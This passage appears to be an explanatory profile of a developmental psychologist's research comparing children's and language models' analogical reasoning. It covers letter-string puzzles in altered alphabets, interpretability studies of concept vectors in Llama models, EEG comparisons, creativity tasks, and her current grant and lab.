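Psychologists were already arguing about altered alphabets when Stevenson's study appeared. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu had reported in 2023 that GPT-3 solved letter-string problems better than college students. Martha Lewis and Mitchell replied in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024) with versions unlikely to have appeared in training data, such as puzzles in a shuffled alphabet. According to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), 136 people solved 75 per cent of Lewis and Mitchell's problems on average,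 compared with 49 per cent for GPT-3, 45 per cent for GPT-4 and 35 per cent for GPT-3.5.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, offered a different explanation. Solving a puzzle in a shuffled alphabet requires finding each letter's position in the list, and language models are bad at counting, so a model might understand the analogy and still fail. When the researchers asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters of a shuffled alphabet were, it answered correctly only 11 per cent of the time.

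Webb and colleagues then let GPT-4 write and run computer code. GPT-4 had solved 22 per cent of the shuffled puzzles on its own, but with code it did about as well as people. It used the code only to turn letters into positions, which nobody had told it to do. When they told the same system not to run code, its score fell back to 22 per cent. Letting GPT-4 reason in words before answering helped less, and it still did worse than people. Webb and colleagues compare this to testing young children, who may also fail a task because of a demand that has little to do with the ability being tested.

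Stevenson and colleagues point out that children need no code for such puzzles, and Webb and colleagues agree that people do not solve them that way. Two checks in the letter-string study test the counting explanation more directly. In one, the researchers asked the models for the character one or two places before or after a given one. Claude did well in all three alphabets, yet its score on the analogies fell from 68 to 46 per cent. Trouble finding positions therefore cannot fully explain Claude's drop, unless finding a position is harder within an analogy than as a separate question.

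In the other check, the models tried analogies that each used only one rule. They could repeat characters in any alphabet, but with the symbols, all of them had trouble going back or skipping one. Stevenson and colleagues conclude that the models have no flexible idea of an alphabet as an ordered list. But Webb's explanation also predicts this result, because repeating a character is the only rule that doesn't depend on position.

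The order of the symbols also mattered. In a smaller rerun, the researchers arranged them by their Unicode values, the numbers computers use to identify characters. Claude's score on the symbols rose from 40 to 72 per cent, the same as its Greek score in that rerun, and Gemma's rose from 4 to 36. Llama improved only from 20 to 28, and GPT-4o stayed at 60. Stevenson and colleagues note that all the models still did worse on the symbols than on Latin letters. Both orders would seem equally arbitrary to a person, so Claude's improvement supports the view that it relied on sequences it knew from training. Its poor result on symbols therefore depended largely on the order the researchers had originally chosen.

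Some of the models' "errors" were reasonable answers. If `a b` changes to `a c`, the rule could be "replace the last letter with c", which turns `g h` into `g c`. The children and adults never answered this way, but 13 per cent of GPT-4o's answers and 21 per cent of Gemma's were of this kind. Counting them as correct would raise GPT-4o from 65 to 78 per cent over all three alphabets, above the children's 66. It would bring Llama to 68, Claude to 63 and Gemma to 59. Such answers show that a model preferred a different rule from the one people chose, not that it failed to find a rule.

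Finally, the models had to answer at once, whereas a child could look along the list and count before answering. In their 2024 preprint, Stevenson and colleagues told the models to reply with the answer and "no other words or text", and capped replies at ten tokens (words or pieces of words). The study is good evidence that children coped better with a new alphabet than these four models did when answering immediately, but much weaker evidence that the models could not reason by analogy.

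### Why did the children transfer so easily?

The children's steady scores do not contradict Stevenson's thesis, in which training on animal analogies did not help children with geometric ones. The thesis measured the effect of training, while the letter-string study had no training or comparison group and tested only whether children did equally well in each alphabet. The children in the thesis could have been just as good at shapes as at animals even if the training made no difference.

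The new problems were also much more similar to the old ones than in the thesis, since only the characters changed. The same five rules were repeated in the same order, so by the last alphabet a child had already seen each rule twice. This practice may have made up for the less familiar characters. Stevenson and colleagues call the transfer to symbols "far transfer", but by the standards of the thesis it would be near transfer at most.

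The models had a similar chance to learn, because each prompt included all the earlier questions and answers, but this didn't always help. When the researchers left the earlier questions out in another small rerun with the symbols, Llama's score rose from 20 to 43 per cent, while Claude's fell from 40 to 20.

### Newer models

No one seems to have published results for the leading models of 2026 on these letter strings. These models would probably do much better, since they can work through a problem before answering and run code. *Assessing the Relational Abilities of Large Language Models and Large Reasoning Models*, a study of verbal logic problems, offers some indirect evidence. Llama 3.1 405B, one of Stevenson's four models, did markedly worse on analogies than on several other kinds of problem. GPT OSS 20B and 120B, which are trained to reason step by step, solved at least 80 per cent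 of every kind of problem, including analogies.

In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), two small models, Qwen 3-4B and a Gemma model, mostly solved puzzles that go forward one letter once they had seen two examples. Going back one letter was harder for them, as it had been for the larger models and the children in Stevenson's study.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently 18 models answered 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four similar questions. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When they had to get every question in a family right on repeated tries, their average fell to 86 per cent. The best model reached 92 per cent. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra.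 Kelly and colleagues list A:B::C:? analogies among their categories, but the final exam contains none, so the results are evidence about consistency, not analogy. Still, the best models have become far more consistent than the four Stevenson tested were across alphabets.

Of the remaining errors in the exam, 73 per cent involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. Picture puzzles seem to be harder for current models than text ones. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no mistakes on the maths questions the researchers analysed, but neither these two nor Gemini 3 Flash scored high on matrix puzzles, which resemble AnimaLogica.

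The models may fail matrix puzzles because they misperceive the figures. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on other visual tasks. It attributed 53 per cent to errors in perception, 41 per cent to errors in inferring what the picture did not show, and 5 per cent to errors in abstract reasoning. Nobody has yet classified failures on matrix puzzles this way, so the models may instead see the figures correctly and miss the rule.

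## What is she working on now, and what does she say about AI?

In October 2025 the Dutch Research Council (NWO) announced that Stevenson would receive a Vidi grant, which pays up to €850,000 per project and helps researchers develop their own line of research and their own group. The grant is for developing methods to study how people and AI systems solve problems, as well as how many they solve. It is hard to tell from a score alone whether a model misread a puzzle or missed its rule.

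### "How smart is AI really?"

The project is titled "How smart is AI really? Methods for investigating intelligence in humans and AI". According to the University of Amsterdam's summary, nobody can answer that question yet, because people and AI learn, remember and process information too differently for methods designed to test one to suit the other. In Stevenson's earlier studies, for example, the creativity test was probably already in GPT-3's training data, and the models tested on letter-string problems could not stop to count as children could.

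The grant also pays for a doctoral project, due to start on 1 September 2026. Stevenson leads it, with Jelle Zuidema of the university's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation as promotor (the formal supervisor of a Dutch doctorate) and Micha Heilbron, an assistant professor of cognitive AI, as co-promotor. The student will compare how children, adults and AI models solve reasoning problems, and how children and models change as they learn. According to the vacancy, reposted on the job site University Positions, applicants should be able to collect data from people, preferably including eye movements or brain activity, and to examine the inner workings of AI models.

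Two of the planned methods come from the same tradition as Stevenson's thesis. Researchers can use item response theory to check whether an item is harder for models than for children who do equally well overall, much as she once checked for items that put minority children at a disadvantage. Latent change score models estimate how much someone has changed between two tests while allowing for measurement error.

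Both methods normally need many respondents who differ from one another, but fifty runs of GPT-4o are closer to one respondent taking the test fifty times than to fifty children taking it once. The researchers will also have to decide what counts as learning in a model. A model can pick up a rule from examples in a prompt, which has no lasting effect, or from further training, which changes the model.

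### Her lab and collaborators

Stevenson leads the CreAI Lab, which studies intelligence and creativity in people and AI. Its *Team* page lists postdoctoral researcher Tamar Johnson, doctoral students Gustaw Opiełka and Christopher Pinier, and a master's student. The lab's outside collaborators include van der Maas, Heilbron, Melanie Mitchell and the American creativity researcher Roger Beaty. The lab also joins monthly meetings at the A.D. de Groot Center for Cognitive AI.

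Another NWO grant funds a project called "Learning to solve analogies: Why do children excel where AI models fail?". The title is now out of date, at least for word analogies, which the best models solve better than children do.

In the academic year 2026/27 she is also a fellow at NIAS, the Netherlands Institute for Advanced Study, in a group on "the ABCs of analogy" (abstraction, broad generalisation and composition). The other members are the linguist Lucia Donatelli, who coordinates the group, and Martha Lewis (NIAS, 2026). Lewis works on neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, and wrote the study of shuffled alphabets with Mitchell.

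Stevenson's part is to trace how analogical reasoning develops in children and in AI. According to her NIAS fellowship page, children usually move from associative to relational answers between the ages of four and eight. That age must depend on how hard the problems are, since even 12-year-olds failed many of the harder word analogies in her own study.

### What the process consists of

Psychologists divide analogical reasoning into several processes, which need not happen in a fixed order. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, explain five of them with the analogy "planet is to sun as electron is to nucleus":

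- Retrieval is recalling the electron and nucleus from memory when the planet and sun come up.
- Mapping is seeing that the electron plays the same part in the atom as the planet does in the solar system.
- Rerepresentation is changing how one describes either system so that they match better, for example by treating all the planets as a group.
- Abstraction is arriving at the general idea of things held in orbit by a central force.
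- Encoding is how one stores all this in memory, which affects whether one can find it again later.

Petersen and colleagues point out that a solver who chooses from given options can skip retrieval, the step of finding a useful comparison unaided. Stevenson's word analogies were multiple-choice, so they are better evidence about mapping than about retrieval. Her group has since looked for signs of abstraction inside the models.

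### Do models hold abstract concepts?

A person who knows what opposites are can use the idea in English, in French or on a multiple-choice test. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) looked for something equally general in two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. These models contain many attention heads, small components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Each head outputs a list of numbers, or vector, so researchers can measure how similar a head's outputs are for two prompts.

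The prompts gave five examples of a relation and then a new word, as in "hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?". The relations were opposites, categories (table → furniture) and translation. The researchers presented each relation as open questions in two languages or language pairs, and as multiple-choice questions. They then looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, whatever the format, and added up the outputs of the best three. They call the result a concept vector.

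For opposites and categories, the concept vectors were very similar across languages (0.8 on average, where 1 means identical) and slightly less similar between open and multiple-choice questions (0.7). The vectors could match the right relation even when the model's answer was wrong, so a wrong answer on an analogy is weak evidence that a model has missed the relation.

The results were different for "previous" and "next", the concepts that letter-string analogies depend on. The researchers scored each head on how closely its outputs followed the concept. The best head scored 0.75 for the verbal relations, but no head scored above 0.16 for "previous" and "next". The larger model still gave the next or previous item in familiar lists, such as the days of the week, 98 per cent of the time.

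The same model solved 35 per cent of the letter-string puzzles with the ordinary alphabet, 10 per cent when two letters of the alphabet were out of place and none when ten or more were. It solved 15 per cent with symbols. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the model generalises poorly because it lacks a reusable concept of "next".

This is the most direct evidence for Stevenson's view that models lack an abstract idea of an alphabet, but it has several weaknesses. The researchers used only 20 puzzles per alphabet. They looked for the concept only in linear form, and acknowledge that it may exist in a more complicated one. They also did not test whether adding the missing concept would improve the answers.

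Their tasks for "next" may also have been less alike than an English and a French question about opposites. In one, the model had to continue a familiar list, such as by giving Tuesday after Monday. In another, it saw a row of words, dots and an asterisk, and had to find the first word after the asterisk, skipping any dots. A model could use different methods for these tasks and still have a concept of order.

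### Which concepts drive the answers?

A follow-up paper, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026), compared concept vectors with function vectors, which other researchers had introduced, using four models, seven relations and 1,050 prompts. To find the heads for a function vector, researchers first change the examples in a prompt so that they no longer share a relation ("house → cold, eagle → small"). They then copy in one head's output from intact prompts and see whether the right answer becomes more likely. The heads that increase that likelihood most make up the function vector.

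The two methods picked out almost entirely different heads. Their top 20 lists shared between zero and four heads, depending on the model. The function vectors also depended heavily on the format of the question. In one experiment, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed opposites with French translations and ended with the word "salty". Without intervention, the model gave a 49 per cent probability to the beginning of the French translation, "salé", and 2 per cent to "sweet".

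They then took a vector for "opposite" from prompts in one of three formats and added it to the model's internal state. The table shows which continuation gained most, in percentage points.

| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions, English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open questions, French | "su" (as in "sucré"), +31 | "sweet", +54 |
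| Multiple choice, English | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector encoded the format as well as the relation, while the concept vector led to "sweet" every time. But concept vectors had little effect unless the prompt already contained examples of the relation. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that models do form abstract concepts but answer mainly in ways tied to the format. They suggest that the concept heads may detect a task that the function heads then carry out, or may be a backup that the model seldom needs.

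A model can have an abstract concept and still do badly when the format changes, so poor transfer doesn't prove that the concept is missing. The follow-up did not include "previous" and "next", and nobody seems to have repeated that part of the 2025 study with other models.

### Comparing models with brains

If models reason as people do, their internal states might also resemble brain activity. In *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition*, Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues (2025) tested this with 25 adults and eight open models. The adults saw rows of icons that followed one of eight patterns, such as ABCDDCBA, and chose the missing last icon from four options. The full experiment had 400 puzzles over five sessions. Electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity (EEG) while a camera tracked the eyes. The models got the same puzzles with words in place of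 icons.

People solved 82 per cent of the puzzles on average. The three largest models, with about 70 billion parameters each, solved between 75 and 82 per cent, and the other five solved fewer than 40 per cent. Llama 3.3 70B was almost exactly as accurate as people, but it tended to fail on different patterns (its scores across the eight patterns had a correlation of only 0.27 with people's). Qwen 2.5 72B was slightly less accurate, but its scores had a correlation of 0.71 with people's. Total scores don't show this difference, which is why the Vidi project cannot rely on them.

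To compare models with brains, the researchers measured how different the brain signals were for each pair of patterns, did the same for each model's internal states, and correlated the two sets of differences. They used brain signals recorded at the front of the head when a person's eyes settled on an icon. The correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.25, and none was statistically significant (p-values from 0.12 to 0.20).

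Pinier and colleagues still see signs of a resemblance, because these correlations were reliably higher than those for brain activity around the button press or during rest. But that comparison treats the eight models as independent, even though their internal states grouped the patterns in very similar ways, so the eight correlations are close to one result repeated eight times.

The resemblance also hardly depended on how well a model solved the puzzles. If it came from successful reasoning, one would expect the best models to resemble people more than the models that failed most of the time. It could come from something simpler, such as the number of different icons in a row, which ranged from two to five. The study shows a way to compare models with brains, but it is very weak evidence that models and people reason alike.

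Three newer closed models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 99 to 100 per cent of the puzzles. The researchers could not include them in the brain comparison because outsiders cannot inspect their internal states. The Vidi project will face the same problem with the strongest models unless their developers give it access.

### How people and models move between ideas

Stevenson's first study of GPT-3's creativity assessed finished ideas, while *Characterising the Creative Process in Humans and Large Language Models* (Nath, Dayan and Stevenson, 2024) looked at the order in which ideas came. Someone who suggests using a brick to break a window, then a lock, then a nut is being persistent, because all three ideas are about breaking things, whereas someone who suggests using it as a doll's house, then an exercise weight, then a coaster is being flexible.

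The researchers gave 220 students ten minutes to come up with creative uses for a brick, ten for a paperclip, and two to name animals. Eight models did the same tasks five times at each of eleven randomness settings, which gave 440 sets of responses. A computer program sorted the responses into categories, such as 26 for the brick. It counted a jump whenever a response fell into a new category and differed enough in meaning from the one before.

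In the brick and paperclip tasks, people and models made similar numbers of jumps on average. Individual models tended towards one style, but some changed with the object. Llama and Gemini were mostly persistent with the brick and flexible with the paperclip. The randomness setting did not affect the number of jumps in these tasks. When naming animals, the models stayed within a category far more than people did. The researchers left out two models that listed animals in alphabetical order.

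Persistent and flexible people were about equally original, but flexible models were more original than persistent ones. Nath and colleagues take this as a difference in how creativity works in people and models. However, the study included only eight models, and the more capable ones may have been both more flexible and more original without either trait causing the other.

The models were also more original than the students overall, whereas students had been more original than GPT-3 two years earlier. This time, a scoring program based on ChatGPT rated originality, and it may have given higher scores to answers like its own. It also did not measure usefulness, so a strange answer could score well even if it would not work.

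Nath and colleagues suggest that a persistent person could work with a flexible model to get more varied ideas. They also advise researchers who replace human participants with models to use several models, because a single one is unlikely to show the range of styles found among people.

The CreAI Lab's publication list includes two more papers from 2025 that compare creative work by humans and AI. *Pencils to Pixels*, by Nath, del Cuvillo y Schröder and Stevenson, compares drawings by children, adults and AI. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, by Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, compares short stories.

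### What she says about AI

Stevenson's public statements since 2023 are mostly about what AI can and cannot do. According to the October 2025 summary of her Vidi project, AI models are apparently "rapidly developing human-like intelligence". In a December 2025 University of Amsterdam press release, she said that "language models still have a lot of trouble understanding visual puzzles". According to the description of her 2026/27 fellowship, analogical reasoning is beginning to emerge in language models, but they have difficulty with abstraction and generalisation. The description does not settle whether they truly reason or reproduce associations and memorised patterns.

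Her approach to AI draws on an older interest in human intelligence. On her University of Amsterdam profile, she says the question behind her research is "How do people get to be so smart?" In the fellowship, she also asks how children's development could help improve AI reasoning.

She seems to have said very little in public about AI risk or regulation, or about whether children should use AI. The closest thing to a statement on safety is in the Vidi summary, which says the project will "shed light on how to safely utilise AI in our daily lives" but does not explain what safe use would involve.
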